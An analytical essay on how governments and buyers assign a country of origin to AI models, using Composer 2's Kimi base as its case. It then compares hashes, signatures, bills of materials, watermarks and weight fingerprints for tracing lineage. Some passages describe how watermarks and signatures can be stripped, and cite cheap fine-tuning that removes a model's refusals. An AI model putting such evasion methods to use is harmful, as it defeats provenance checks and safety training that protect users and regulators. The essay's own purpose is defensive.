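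The mandatory ban does not cover Composer 2, because neither Moonshot nor Anysphere is DeepSeek or, as far as anyone has reported, is funded by High Flyer. Guidance against Moonshot would clearly cover Kimi. It would cover Composer 2 only if Moonshot "developed" a model that Anysphere finished, and the Act leaves that open.

The Secretary can also waive the prohibitions case by case for research, testing, counterterrorism and other military operations, or mission-critical functions. This is sensible because the military needs to run DeepSeek's models to study them.

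### Other bans and bills

AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 6604* covers a separate ban on DeepSeek for intelligence agencies' systems. In October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security banned DeepSeek's technology from the IT systems of all federal civilian agencies, according to the House Select Committee on China's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026). Banning one company by name avoids the need to define a Chinese model, but it leaves out Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu, whose models American companies can download just as easily.

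The *No Adversarial AI Act*, which Representative John Moolenaar introduced in the U.S. Congress in June 2025, would go further. As introduced, the bill would have a federal council on procurement security list any AI "produced or developed by a foreign adversary", meaning the same four covered nations. The government would publish the list and update it at least every 180 days. An owner could get a model removed by certifying, with evidence, that no foreign adversary had produced or developed it, if the council agreed.

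For Composer 2, Anysphere could submit such a certificate and point to its American staff and its own training work. The council could reply that Moonshot developed most of the model. The parts of the bill that govern listing and removal contain no rule about base models, so the council would have to invent one. The bill's original text tells agency heads to "review and consider" listed AI for removal and lets them approve exceptions like those in the defence act. This is weaker than Moolenaar's description of the bill as a ban on foreign adversaries' models in federal IT systems. Congress had not passed the bill by the time of the October order.

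A third approach, meant to protect American models from copying, bases nationality on ownership. U.S. Congress' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) is a bill against foreign adversaries who extract the key features of "closed-source, American-owned" models. Ownership suits that purpose because the owner suffers the loss. However, another bill before Congress bases a model's nationality on its developer.

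### The General Services Administration changes its mind

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the federal government, proposed the strictest rule. *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a draft contract clause GSA released in March, required contractors to use only "American AI Systems", defined as those "developed and produced in the United States". It also prohibited foreign AI systems, including any AI components "manufactured, developed, or controlled by non-U.S. entities".

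The definition depends on where a model was developed, while the prohibition depends on who developed it. A model that an American company developed at its London office could therefore fall outside the definition without being prohibited, and one developed at a French company's laboratory in Boston could meet the definition but still be prohibited. The draft also did not distinguish between rivals and allies, so a model from Mistral in Paris was as unacceptable as one from DeepSeek. Contractors would have had to report whether they had modified a system to comply with another government's rules, presumably including the EU's AI Act.

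Composer 2 would have failed the draft's test, because its base model is a component developed by a non-U.S. entity. But many other products might have failed too, because AI developers build on open-source software with contributors all over the world, and the draft had no exception for small or harmless components.

Industry objected strongly, and GSA published a revision in June. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), the revision replaced the ban with a duty to "maximize" the use of large language models "developed, managed, and operated" by companies that are incorporated in the United States, subject to American law and free of foreign control. The test no longer considers where the work is done. Incidental foreign parts, such as open-source components, published research and infrastructure that companies operate globally, are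 acceptable if they bring no security or control risk.

The revision is also narrower in scope. It applies only when a language model processes government data, and it exempts models inside common commercial products, such as word processors. It assigns separate duties to four kinds of supplier, including the company that develops a model and the company that runs it.

Composer 2 is a hard case under the new wording. A contractor could argue that Kimi's published weights are an open-source component. That argument seems weak, because the component has to be incidental and a base model is the foundation of the product. Even if GSA rejected it, the contractor might still use Composer 2 after showing that it had used American models as much as it could, because a duty to maximise allows exceptions. The contracting officer would probably decide.

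GSA took written comments until 3 August 2026, and the clause still appears to be a proposal as of early December. Among other things, GSA asked whether the clause deals adequately with foreign control where someone could covertly change a model "without changing the contracting entity". GSA evidently knows that the name on the contract is weak evidence of who controls the model.

### When does retraining make a new product?

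Customs officials have long faced the same question with physical goods. Under American trade law, a product made from foreign materials originates in the country where it last underwent a "substantial transformation", which means becoming a new and different article with its own name, character or use. The wording goes back to a 1908 Supreme Court case, which held that imported corks were still corks after a brewer had cleaned and coated them for use in beer bottles.

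Software is harder to assign to a country because the important work may leave no visible trace. In *Data General v. United States* (1982), the Court of International Trade decided that programming foreign-made memory chips in the United States substantially transformed them, since a blank chip could not do the job for which customers bought it. In later rulings on software itself, the customs service has looked mainly at the country where the developer carries out the "software build", which turns source code into a program that a computer can run.

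Language models have no exact equivalent of this step. The closest is the first round of training, which turns random numbers into a working model. That test would point to Moonshot as the source of Composer 2, since Anysphere started with a model that already worked. Anysphere's contribution could be compared to programming the blank chip or to coating the cork, depending on how much it changed the model's abilities.

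The three parts of the test don't settle it either. Composer 2 has a new name, but a name is easy to change. Its use is narrower than that of a general model, although a general model can write code too. To assess its character, officials would need to compare the two models' behaviour. Thomson Reuters's statement that it "substantially retrained" Qwen somewhat resembles an importer's claim of substantial transformation, but no customs ruling appears to have applied the test to model weights. Customs officers would also rarely have reason to ask about a downloaded model's origin, because it doesn't pass through a port.

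I expect light fine-tuning to fail the test and very heavy retraining to pass, but lawyers could argue for either country in a wide range of cases in between.

### National models "from scratch"

Governments that pay for national models also have to decide what makes a model national. South Korea ran a contest for state support in which companies had to train their models from scratch. In January 2026 the head of another AI company accused one contestant, the start-up Upstage, of deriving its model from one made by China's Zhipu. Upstage opened its training records to outside experts, and the accuser apologised.

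The science ministry eliminated Naver, the country's largest search company, from the same contest for lack of independence. Naver had trained its own language model but used a ready-made part from Alibaba's Qwen to process images. It argued that this part was standard and replaceable, and that the core of the model was its own. The ministry had in effect adopted the rule in GSA's March draft, under which one foreign component is enough to disqualify a model. Such a strict rule is easier to defend in a contest than in purchasing, because the contest money was meant to find out whether Korean companies could build every part themselves.

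The Indian government chose the start-up Sarvam in April 2025 to build a national model from scratch. A month later Sarvam released a separate model, Sarvam-M, built on one from the French company Mistral, and critics who expected a homegrown model asked what was Indian about it. Sarvam had disclosed the base model and done its own training in Indian languages. Sarvam-M was therefore Indian by its developer's place of incorporation and French by its base model, much as Taiwan's TAIDE is Taiwanese and American.

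Upstage could clear its name because it had kept good records. Naver and Sarvam had both used somebody else's weights, and their cases differ mainly because only Naver had entered a contest that forbade it.

### Disclosure and the House report

According to the Reuters story on AsiaOne, the Treasury Department and the White House science office have discussed requiring disclosure of Chinese models on websites. This "name and shame" campaign would aim to discourage use of the models without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. Reuters could not establish whether the idea was gaining support or would become a formal rule.

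Such a rule would have to deal with indirect use. Airbnb knows that it runs Qwen, but a bank whose programmers use Cursor may be using Composer 2, and it would have had no reason to suspect a Chinese base before the outside developer discovered it. If the rule covered only companies that download the weights themselves, the bank would have nothing to report. If it also covered everyone further down the chain, the bank would depend on what Anysphere chose to tell it.

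On 20 November 2026, the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China released a report on American companies' use of Chinese models. The committees had opened their inquiry in April with letters asking Airbnb and Anysphere how they used Chinese models, why they used them and what contact they had had with the developers, according to Nextgov's *House panels probe Airbnb, Anysphere over use of Chinese AI models* (2026). They added the delivery company DoorDash in July.

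The committees found that Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads over the past year on the leading website for open models. Bot Mutiny adds that the best American open-weight model came tenth in the latest independent ranking that the committees reviewed, behind six Chinese ones. Payments to Chinese developers are a poor measure of how much their models are used. Airbnb and DoorDash had paid nothing to any Chinese developer and had no commercial agreement with one, yet DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models, spending at least $5,000 on computing and operating costs for each.

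In the foreword, the chairmen compare the models to network equipment from Huawei, the Chinese manufacturer, which small American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked. Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to remove equipment made by Huawei and its rival ZTE. The chairmen think models will be harder to remove, because a company can download one, adapt it, rename it and pass it into other products without disclosing its origin. Composer 2 fits this description fairly well.

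One group of the 12 recommendations is headed "Know What Is Running". The proposals most relevant to identification are a standard for recording a model's provenance and an "AI bill of materials", which would list the models behind a product so that a buyer could trace their origins. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, also lists systematic evaluation of Chinese models and a bar on using them for federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. The bar on federal work would have a narrow waiver process.

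A bill of materials seems the best of these ideas. It would record Anysphere as the maker of Composer 2 and Moonshot as the maker of its base model, so nobody would have to choose one country for the whole product. A ban on "Chinese-developed" models would still require that choice.

Congress is also working on the Open-Source AI Leadership Act, which would encourage the adoption of American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Even a promotional measure like this requires a way to tell which models are American. Reuters names Nvidia's Nemotron family among the American alternatives, but some Nemotron models descend from Qwen.

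Airbnb told Reuters that its AI activity "runs overwhelmingly on US-origin models". It said that it uses only a few Chinese models and keeps data and operations separate from their developers. DoorDash told the committees that it could replace most of its Chinese models almost immediately, although one embedded in a larger system might take six months. Neither SpaceX, which owns Anysphere, nor Moonshot immediately responded to Reuters. The Chinese embassy in Washington said that Beijing opposes politicising trade and technology, which would "only stifle global AI advances". PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* reported that an embassy spokesperson responded to the distillation charges by objecting to "unjustified suppression" of Chinese companies and saying that China takes intellectual property seriously.

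### What a country label is good for

The best argument for a label is that a government can legally compel a developer to act. China's intelligence law of 2017 requires organisations to assist the state's intelligence work, so Beijing could order a developer to hand over customers' data or to alter a model before release. This is a strong reason to care where the company is if its service runs in China, but a weaker one if an American business runs downloaded weights on American servers. According to IANS, the committees themselves accepted that running a model this way substantially reduces the risk of sending user data directly to China.

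If somebody had hidden a flaw in Kimi before its release, Anysphere's further training might not have removed it. For this risk, the base model's country matters much more than where Anysphere is incorporated.

Dependence is a separate concern. A company that has downloaded a model can keep using it even if the developer changes its terms, but it may want the next version. The House committees point out that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that China has not yet decided how to balance openness against control. In July, Xi Jinping called in the same speech for encouraging open source and for keeping AI secure and controllable.

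DoorDash's figures suggest that dependence is moderate at present. A replacement that takes six months is expensive, but much less so than removing equipment from thousands of radio towers. The country that matters here is the home of the next base model's developer. For Composer 2, that country could stop being China as soon as Anysphere picked a different base.

Procurement is the simplest case. A government may prefer to spend its money on domestic companies, as it does with steel, and then incorporation and control are the right tests of a model's nationality. GSA's June revision is reasonable for that purpose.

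A label is much less useful as a guide to how a model behaves. The committees cite researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics. This is worrying, but finding out which models do this requires testing them. The committees' other main example is Zhipu's newest open-weight model, which can build complete cyberattacks by itself. An estimated $4,400 would be enough to cut its rate of refusing harmful requests from roughly 95% to between 3% and 6%. An American model with the same abilities and published weights would be dangerous for the same reason.

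Remler (2026), in *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, argues against both banning Chinese models and ignoring their risks. The chairmen could answer that testing is not enough, since they warn in their report that ordinary evaluations may miss differences in behaviour and security. If they are right, a model's history is valuable evidence because the tests are poor. I think this is the strongest case for an origin identifier, but it supports a record of lineage far more than a single country name. Labelling Composer 2 American, for example, would have hidden the lineage that a cautious buyer wanted to know.

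How much caution is warranted also depends on what the model is used for. Reuters reported in September that a US government website was using an Alibaba model to help people search proposed federal regulations. The documents are public, so there is little for a foreign developer to steal. The sensible worry is that the model might skew results on subjects the Chinese government cares about, which an official could check in an afternoon by running the same searches on another model.

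## Can an identifier stay attached to weights that anyone can copy?

A record of a model's lineage is useful only if someone who has the model can find the record. Developers of open-weight models can store an identifier alongside the weights, register a hash of the files, sign the files, publish a list of the model's components, or train a hidden mark into the model. Hashes and signatures identify files precisely, but they stop matching if anyone changes the files. A hidden mark is copied with the weights, but it identifies the model with less certainty, and further training can gradually erase it.

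### Names and metadata

The simplest identifier is a line of text, such as "Developer: Example Lab, country A". The developer can put it in the model's name, on its model card or in a metadata field inside the files. People can read it without special software, but anyone with a copy of the weights can change it in seconds without affecting how the model works.

Cisco warns that people can fake the documentation on open model repositories and remove or change metadata. Often nobody checks the claims, so a publisher can describe a modified copy of someone else's model as "trained from scratch". Two models can also have matching configuration files, which describe their architecture, without one being a copy of the other, because models from Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral use the same building blocks.

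Poor record-keeping may be a bigger problem than fraud. Cisco also finds that organisations often keep no clear record of the changes they make when they fine-tune a downloaded model. A label is still useful because most publishers have no reason to lie, but it proves only what the last person to edit it wrote.

### Hashes in a register

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short code. SHA-256, a common one, produces 256 bits, which people usually write as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same code, and changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different one. A register could use hashes as follows:

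1. The developer computes a hash of each file in the release, and then one combined hash for the whole set.
2. It sends the combined hash to the register, along with its name and country.
3. Anyone who later obtains the files computes the hash again and looks it up.

A matching hash shows that the files are identical to the registered ones, wherever they came from and whatever they are now called. Every exact copy has the same hash, so copying doesn't remove the identifier, but the hash also can't distinguish a hospital's copy from a fraudster's. Both share one register entry, whereas an aircraft's marks identify a single aircraft. A hash also doesn't show who made the model, so whoever runs the register would have to check that the first person to submit it was entitled to.

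The bigger weakness is that comparing hashes shows only whether files match exactly. Suppose the laboratory in country A publishes a model with 70 billion weights, about 140 GB at 16 bits per weight, and registers the hash of its files.

A hobbyist then quantises the model to 4 bits, or half a byte, per weight, which shrinks it to 35 GB, or slightly more with the scaling factors usually included. Four bits can represent only 16 values, so the software rounds each weight to the nearest of 16 levels. If the nearest levels were 0.02 and 0.03, a weight of 0.0287 would become 0.03. The small loss of accuracy in the Finnish test on patient records suggests that the result is nearly the same model. But the new files contain different bytes, so their hash doesn't match the registered one. An official who looked up the new hash would find no record, just as if the hobbyist had trained a new model.

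The laboratory could also register the 4-bit versions it makes itself, but it cannot predict the ones other people will make, because different 4-bit methods produce different files. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025) used three such methods in a single set of tests.

Converting the model to another file format also changes the hash, even if every weight keeps its value, because the new file arranges the weights differently. A register could avoid this by hashing the weights in a fixed order rather than hashing the files. The hash would still change after quantisation or fine-tuning, which change the weights' values. *AI Identification* (2026), a proposal for a register based on hashes, would have such changes trigger a new hash and, in some cases, a new registration. This works only if whoever changed the model reports it.

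### Signatures

A digital signature adds a name that others can verify. The signer has a private key, which it keeps secret and uses to make signatures, and a public key, which anyone can use to check them. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, released the first full version of a tool for signing models in April 2025, as Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025), in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, announced. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe the format, which works like this:

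1. The tool hashes every file in the release, including the weights and the configuration.
2. It lists the files and their hashes in a manifest.
3. The developer signs the manifest with its private key, and the tool saves the result as a separate file.
4. A user's tool checks the signature with the public key, hashes the downloaded files again and compares them with the manifest. If one file differs, the check fails.

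A valid signature proves that whoever holds the key approved exactly these files. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), an industry white paper, therefore phrases every claim about a model as one made by a particular signer, "as attested by identity A". Users still have to decide whether to trust A.

The signer also doesn't have to be the developer. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* says that the company has signed all the models it publishes in its catalogue since March 2025. A Llama 3.1 model there has a "Signed" badge, though Meta developed Llama. Users check these signatures against NVIDIA's certificate, so a valid signature shows that the files are the ones NVIDIA released. It doesn't show who trained the model, and it indicates a country only if the certificate does.

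According to the Coalition for Secure AI, signing protects developers from impersonation, because nobody can pass a model off as company B's if B signs everything it releases. That is true as long as people check the signatures. But with Composer 2, the worry was that the company had not disclosed its base model. Signing doesn't prevent this, because anyone who has the weights can discard the original signature and sign the same files with a new key, and the new signature will be valid.

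A signature also cannot ensure that later copies carry it. The software that runs a model needs the weights but not the signature, so a copy without the signature file works just as well. The coalition decided against storing signatures inside the model files because developers would have to adapt an ever-growing number of formats. Storing them there would have done little to keep them attached, since anyone who has a file can rewrite it.

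Once somebody quantises the model, the old signature no longer matches, even if it is still in the folder. Only someone with the laboratory's private key could make a valid new one in its name. The coalition says that whoever fine-tunes, distils or quantises a model must sign the result, ideally with a link back to the earlier signature. Careful companies will do this, but not those that want to hide their base model. The coalition also expects gaps in these chains of signatures where an earlier developer did not provide enough detail.

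Signatures are therefore most useful to organisations that refuse to run anything unsigned, much as a country can turn away an aircraft without valid papers. This is practical only if most reputable models are signed, and adoption is still at an early stage. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) reports that Google's model-sharing site Kaggle and NVIDIA's catalogue had both adopted the format. OpenSSF's *2026 Q1 AI/ML WG and model signing project* (2026) reports that IBM and Cohere followed, but that support on more model-sharing sites and a proper way to record lineage were still only planned.

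### Bills of materials

The AI bill of materials that the House committees recommended is an inventory that software can read. It lists components, training datasets, foundation models and dependencies, according to *OMS model signature and other attestations*, a post by the developer ralphbean. A bank's purchasing software could search the inventory for a base model such as Kimi.

This is the only one of these methods designed to record lineage in full, but it depends on companies being honest. In a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet, Sharif points out that the CycloneDX and SPDX formats document lineage without any cryptographic verification. A company could leave out its base model and the file would still be correctly formatted. A signature on the document would at least show who made the false statement, so customers could stop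 trusting that company or a regulator could fine it.

Even an honest company cannot list the datasets behind its base model if the original developer never disclosed them. Anyone who fine-tunes the model also has to write a new bill of materials that lists the earlier model as a component.

Signatures and bills of materials also do little to help someone who sees only a model's answers. If an insurer's model wrongly rejects a claim, the customer gets a letter but no files to hash or signature to check. Sharif notes that no production system signs each answer in a way that ties it to a particular model version.

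### Marks trained into the model

A developer can instead train a model to behave in a way the developer can later recognise, for example by planting responses. The developer picks secret questions, chooses an unusual answer to each, and fine-tunes the model until it gives those answers. To find out whether an online service is running the model, the developer asks the service those questions. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues, 2025) cites the example of a model that gives Germany's official language as "Deutsch".

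One match might be a coincidence, but many are strong evidence. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (Nasery, Hayase and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheme in which the developer picks each answer at random from three plausible but uncommon candidates. An unrelated model should therefore match each answer at most a third of the time, and the chance of it matching all of 20 is at most about one in 3.5 billion. The researchers planted 24,576 responses in a version of Llama with 8 billion weights, without much loss of ability. They wanted that many because a question may be useless once the developer has revealed it as evidence.

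This need for secrecy makes planted responses a strange public identifier, because only the developer, or a regulator it trusted with the questions, could read the mark, whereas anyone at an airport can read the letters on a fuselage.

The other method is a watermark, a statistical pattern in the model's ordinary text. In a common design, a secret key determines which part of the vocabulary is favoured at each step, and the model is trained to choose favoured tokens (words or pieces of words) slightly more often. Readers don't notice the pattern, but a detector with the key can count the favoured tokens.

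Detecting a weakened watermark depends heavily on how much text is available. Suppose that the watermark favours a quarter of the vocabulary at each step, and that it has faded until the model picks favoured tokens 27% of the time, against 25% by chance. In one answer of 200 tokens, the excess is only about 0.65 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from chance. Across a thousand such answers it is about 21 standard deviations, which is overwhelming evidence of the watermark. A regulator who can question a service a thousand times therefore has a far better chance of identifying the model than a customer with one letter.

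Some watermarks work only for new models. In *OpenStamp*, Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi (2026) detect their watermark by comparing how likely a text is under the marked model and under the unmarked original, which the developer must keep private. As they acknowledge, a developer cannot use the method on a model whose original weights are already public, which rules out the open-weight models that companies have already downloaded.

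### How long the marks last

Someone who has the weights can often remove a mark on purpose. The 2026 survey *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* lists fine-tuning, merging and distillation among the processes that can weaken marks made of planted responses. These are ordinary steps in building a new model, so a company may also erase a mark without knowing it was there. A missing mark is therefore only weak evidence that a model has a different origin, and it is not evidence of bad faith.

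Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues tested the existing watermarking methods in early 2025 and concluded that none was durable enough. *MarkTune* (2025) and *OpenStamp* later tested newer methods. In *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging*, Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues (2026) tried to make an older method last longer. The table gives the share of marked passages that the detector caught. The false alarm rate is the share of unmarked passages that it flagged, and a dash means there is no comparable figure.

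| Test | False alarm rate | Unchanged model | After quantisation | After an even merge with the unmarked original | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gloaguen and colleagues, February 2025 (one typical method) | 5% | 99% | 98–99% | 50% | 22–55% after long training of all weights |
| *MarkTune*, December 2025 | 1% | 96% | 75% | 58% | – |
| Scharff and colleagues, July 2026 | 1% | 98% | – | – | 15–40% |
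| Bakshi and colleagues, August 2026 | 1% | About 100% | About 100% | – | 70–100% after instruction tuning |

Quantisation usually does little harm to a watermark, although *MarkTune* lost about a fifth of its detections at 8 bits. Fine-tuning is the main problem. The high figures for *OpenStamp* were measured after a fairly ordinary kind of fine-tuning, which teaches a model to follow instructions. Its detector then caught every marked passage of news-style text but only 70% of replies to instructions. When Bakshi and colleagues instead trained the model further on general web text, their watermark also weakened, though more slowly than its rivals.

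Scharff and colleagues found that the watermark weakened most in text on the subject of the fine-tuning, where detection fell to 15–25%, compared with 28–40% on other subjects. If a company fine-tunes a marked model on insurance claims, the watermark will probably be weakest in text about insurance claims, which is where an accident investigator would look for it.

Even with a detection rate of 70%, most of the letters a detector flags could be false alarms. Suppose an investigator checks 10,000 letters, of which 100 came from the marked model. The detector would catch 70 of them, but at a false alarm rate of 1% it would also flag 99 of the other 9,900.

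Researchers have made watermarks somewhat more durable. Scharff and colleagues simulated merging while training the watermark into the model, which raised detection after real merges by up to 51 percentage points. Training on more watermarked text also helps. When Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues increased the amount from about 40 million tokens to 9 billion for GPT-2, a small and old model, detection after long fine-tuning rose from 47% to 63%, at a false alarm rate of 1%. They warn that doing this for a large model would be expensive.

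Results conflict on whether planted responses survive fine-tuning. Nasery and colleagues reported that over 60% of 8,192 responses did. Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues tested the same scheme with up to 1,024 responses on a Llama model of the same size, and could not detect it after any of their fine-tuning runs. *PREE* (2025) found that two other schemes fell to nearly zero after extensive fine-tuning, while its own stayed above 50%. Each team was promoting its own method, and their tests differed. Until someone without a stake repeats the tests, a regulator should probably plan on the lower figures.

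The most encouraging result comes from the same paper by Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues, who trained models to carry a watermark that appears mainly when someone writes to them in French. They detected it in all 25 common situations they tried, including after fine-tuning and quantisation, at a cost of about 20 cents for 1,000 questions. The watermark remained detectable because the detector pooled all the answers, so a faint trace in each was enough. But the method requires a service that an investigator can question at length, and it depends partly on outsiders not knowing that French is the trigger. The models had between 1 and 8 billion weights, far fewer than a frontier model.

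The same researchers point out that someone could also plant a mark in a model they don't own and then claim the model as theirs. They expect a court to want other evidence, such as computing logs, electricity bills or training records like those that cleared Upstage.

### What survives which change

In this table, "new name" means that someone publishes the same files under a different model name. "New format" means that the file stores the same weight values in a different arrangement, which should leave a trained-in mark untouched.

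| Method | What a match proves | Who must cooperate | Copying | New name | New format | Quantisation | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name or metadata | What the last editor wrote | Everyone who republishes the model | If the text goes along | Metadata may survive | If the converter keeps it | If the publisher keeps it | If the publisher keeps it |
| Hash in a register | The files are identical to the registered ones | Developer and register | Yes | Yes | No, unless the register hashes the numbers | No | No |
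| Signature | The key's holder approved these exact files | Signer, and users who check | If the signature file goes along | Yes | No | No | No |
| Bill of materials | What its author says went into the model | Every supplier in the chain | If the document goes along | Needs an update | Needs an update | Needs an update | Needs a new document |
| Planted responses | The model probably descends from the marked one | Developer, before release, and whoever keeps the questions | Yes | Yes | Yes | Depends on the scheme | Often not |
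| Watermark | The text probably came from the marked model or a descendant | Developer, before release, and whoever keeps the key | Yes | Yes | Yes | Usually | Weakly, in most tests |

### Why a metal plate is enough for an aircraft

The fireproof plate near an aircraft's main entrance uses no cryptography, and a thief with a screwdriver could probably remove it. It works because there is only one airframe. Inspectors know where to look for the plate, and its absence is suspicious. The aircraft also has to land at airports to earn money, so its owner cannot keep it out of sight for long.

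If someone strips the signature from a copy of a model, the signed original stays on the developer's page, and nothing there reveals that the copy exists. The copy may run on a private computer that no inspector will ever see. Even an inspector who did see it would not find the missing signature suspicious, because so many legitimate models are unsigned.

The plate is also easier to preserve than a mark in a model's weights. It has to survive a fire, but fires are rare, and an airline can repaint the aircraft or replace its engines without touching the plate. The mark has to survive fine-tuning, which is how companies normally adapt a model to their own work.

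A host is better placed to inspect a model because it has the files. It could hash them and check the signature before loading the model for its customers, as the Coalition for Secure AI recommends. When a company runs the weights on its own machines, no one else is in a position to check them.

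## What happens to the identifier when a model is fine-tuned, merged or distilled?

Fine-tuning a model changes its hash, invalidates its signature and can weaken or erase a mark that its developer planted. But the new model's weights and much of its behaviour still resemble the original's. Researchers call a measurable trait of this kind a fingerprint. Developers don't have to plant fingerprints before release, so fingerprinting works on models that are already public. Fingerprints usually reveal a fine-tuned model's base and often a merged model's parents, but they are much less reliable at identifying the model from which another was distilled. They also can't determine who should be legally responsible for the new model, a question the EU has gone furthest in answering.

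### Fingerprints in the weights

Training starts from random numbers, so two developers who train networks of the same shape end up with very different weights. Fine-tuning changes each weight only slightly. The most direct test of shared origin is the cosine similarity between the weights at the same positions in two models. This is 1 if the two lists of numbers are in exact proportion and about 0 if they are unrelated.

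*modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) describes a free tool that fingerprints a model by sampling about half a million weights from each kind of component, always at the same positions. It reads only 100 to 300 megabytes of a 15-gigabyte model. Quantisation, which defeats a hash, barely affects this fingerprint. A version of Mistral 7B at roughly 4 bits per weight had a similarity of 0.998 with the original, compared with 0.003 for an unrelated model of the same shape.

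Cisco's Model Provenance Kit, which is also free, combines five measurements:

- the geometry of the model's embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words or pieces of words;
- the sizes of those embeddings, which reflect how common each word was in the training data;
- the small normalisation layers, which fine-tuning hardly changes;
- how the overall magnitude of the weights varies from the first layer to the last;
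- a direct comparison of weights, much like the one in modelDNA.

The kit turns these into a score between 0 and 1 and treats 0.70 or more as a sign of common origin. The score excludes the tokenizer, which splits text into pieces, because unrelated models often share one.

Cisco tested the kit on 111 pairs of models, 55 related and 56 unrelated, and classified 107 correctly. The kit recognised every ordinary fine-tune and quantised copy, and every model that another organisation had fine-tuned and released under a new name. It also correctly separated Llama 2 from OpenLLaMA, which has the same design but independently trained weights. Cisco attributes the four errors to extreme changes, such as distilling a 12-layer model into one with 4 layers of half the width, or rebuilding a model's vocabulary for a specialist field. Such changes would explain missed relatives, but one of the errors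 must have been a false match between unrelated models, because Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* puts the kit's precision at 98.1%.

### The Nemotron and Qwen study

Chang and colleagues, of Cisco and VAIL, asked whether a model's ancestry is still detectable after a company in another country retrains the model and releases it under its own brand. They chose NVIDIA's Nemotron family because NVIDIA documents which of these models it built on Alibaba's Qwen, which on Meta's Llama and which on its own weights.

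The researchers used two fingerprints, one from Cisco based on a model's weights and one from VAIL based on its behaviour. VAIL's method runs fixed text through a model, approximates the model's response with a simpler linear formula, and turns that formula into a list of numbers. For each Nemotron model, the researchers counted how many Qwen models were among the 15 most similar of the 184 models in Cisco's catalogue and the 100 most similar of the 1,159 in VAIL's. If ancestry left no trace, Qwen's share of these similar models should be close to its share of the whole catalogue, which is the base rate in the last row of this table.

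| Group | Models (Cisco) | Qwen share of neighbours, by weights | Models (VAIL) | Qwen share of neighbours, by behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron built on Qwen | 22 | 20.9% | 27 | 28.1% |
| Nemotron built on NVIDIA's own weights | 9 | 11.9% | 10 | 20.4% |
| Nemotron built on Llama | 6 | 0.0% | 9 | 3.9% |
| Google models, for comparison | 11 | 9.7% | 71 | 14.9% |
| Meta models, for comparison | 11 | 3.6% | 36 | 2.2% |
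| Base rate | 184 | 12.0% | 1,159 | 14.9% |

Both fingerprints put the three Nemotron groups in the order expected from NVIDIA's documentation. In 100,000 random shuffles of the group labels, so clear an order appeared once with VAIL's data and never with Cisco's. Google's and Meta's models, which have no documented Qwen ancestry, had no more Qwen neighbours than the base rate, so the result doesn't just reflect the large number of Qwen models in the catalogues. The evidence is weaker for Nemotron models as a whole. When models were compared by weights, the Qwen share of their neighbours was 1.27 times the base rate, with a margin of error that just includes no effect.

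Individual models also vary widely around these averages. In Cisco's catalogue, the Qwen share ranged from 7% to 33% both for models built on Qwen and for models built on NVIDIA's own weights. In VAIL's catalogue, at least one Qwen-based model had no Qwen models among its 100 nearest neighbours. An official with a single undocumented Nemotron model could not use this measure to find out what NVIDIA had built it from, and would do better to compare it directly with each candidate base.

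NVIDIA's own models resemble Qwen in behaviour but not in weights. NVIDIA has used Qwen models to generate training data, which could leave traces in its models' behaviour without passing on Qwen's weights. Chang and colleagues mention this as one possible explanation but can't distinguish its effect from that of differences between the two catalogues.

They also acknowledge other limits. Many Nemotron models are variants of one another, so 46 models are less evidence than they seem. The study relied on published documentation for the right answers, and a lack of documented Qwen ancestry doesn't prove that Google's and Meta's models are independent of Qwen. Similarity can come from shared data or teachers as well as shared weights, so they treat it as a reason to investigate, not as proof. Both companies also stand to gain commercially if buyers decide that country labels aren't enough, because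 Cisco sells AI security products and VAIL develops fingerprinting technology.

### Error rates outside the vendors

A regulator without access to the weights can compare models by their answers. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* measures how similar two models' outputs are and compares this with the similarity between unrelated models. *Witness Overlap* (2026) repeated the test on 176 models, with better results. The table compares these tests with the two that read weights.

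| Test | What it reads | Related models it found | False matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco | Weights | 94.6% | 1 of 56 unrelated pairs, judging by its precision |
| Bin Adil and Aamir | Weights | 13 of 13 | 0 of 107 unrelated pairs |
| *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* | Answers | 80–90% | 5–10% of the matches it reported |
| *Witness Overlap* | Answers | 146 of 160 | 1 of 2,400 unrelated pairs |

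modelDNA's perfect score is based on only 13 related models, and Bin Adil and Aamir interpret it as "no errors at this scale". They separately scored a model that its developer had expanded from 32 layers to 48, and modelDNA found no match.

Even one false match in 2,400 would matter, because a regulator would compare each suspect model with many candidates. If that rate held generally, checking one model against a thousand unrelated ones would produce at least one false match about a third of the time. After a match, the regulator should therefore ask questions, such as by requesting training records, before imposing a penalty.

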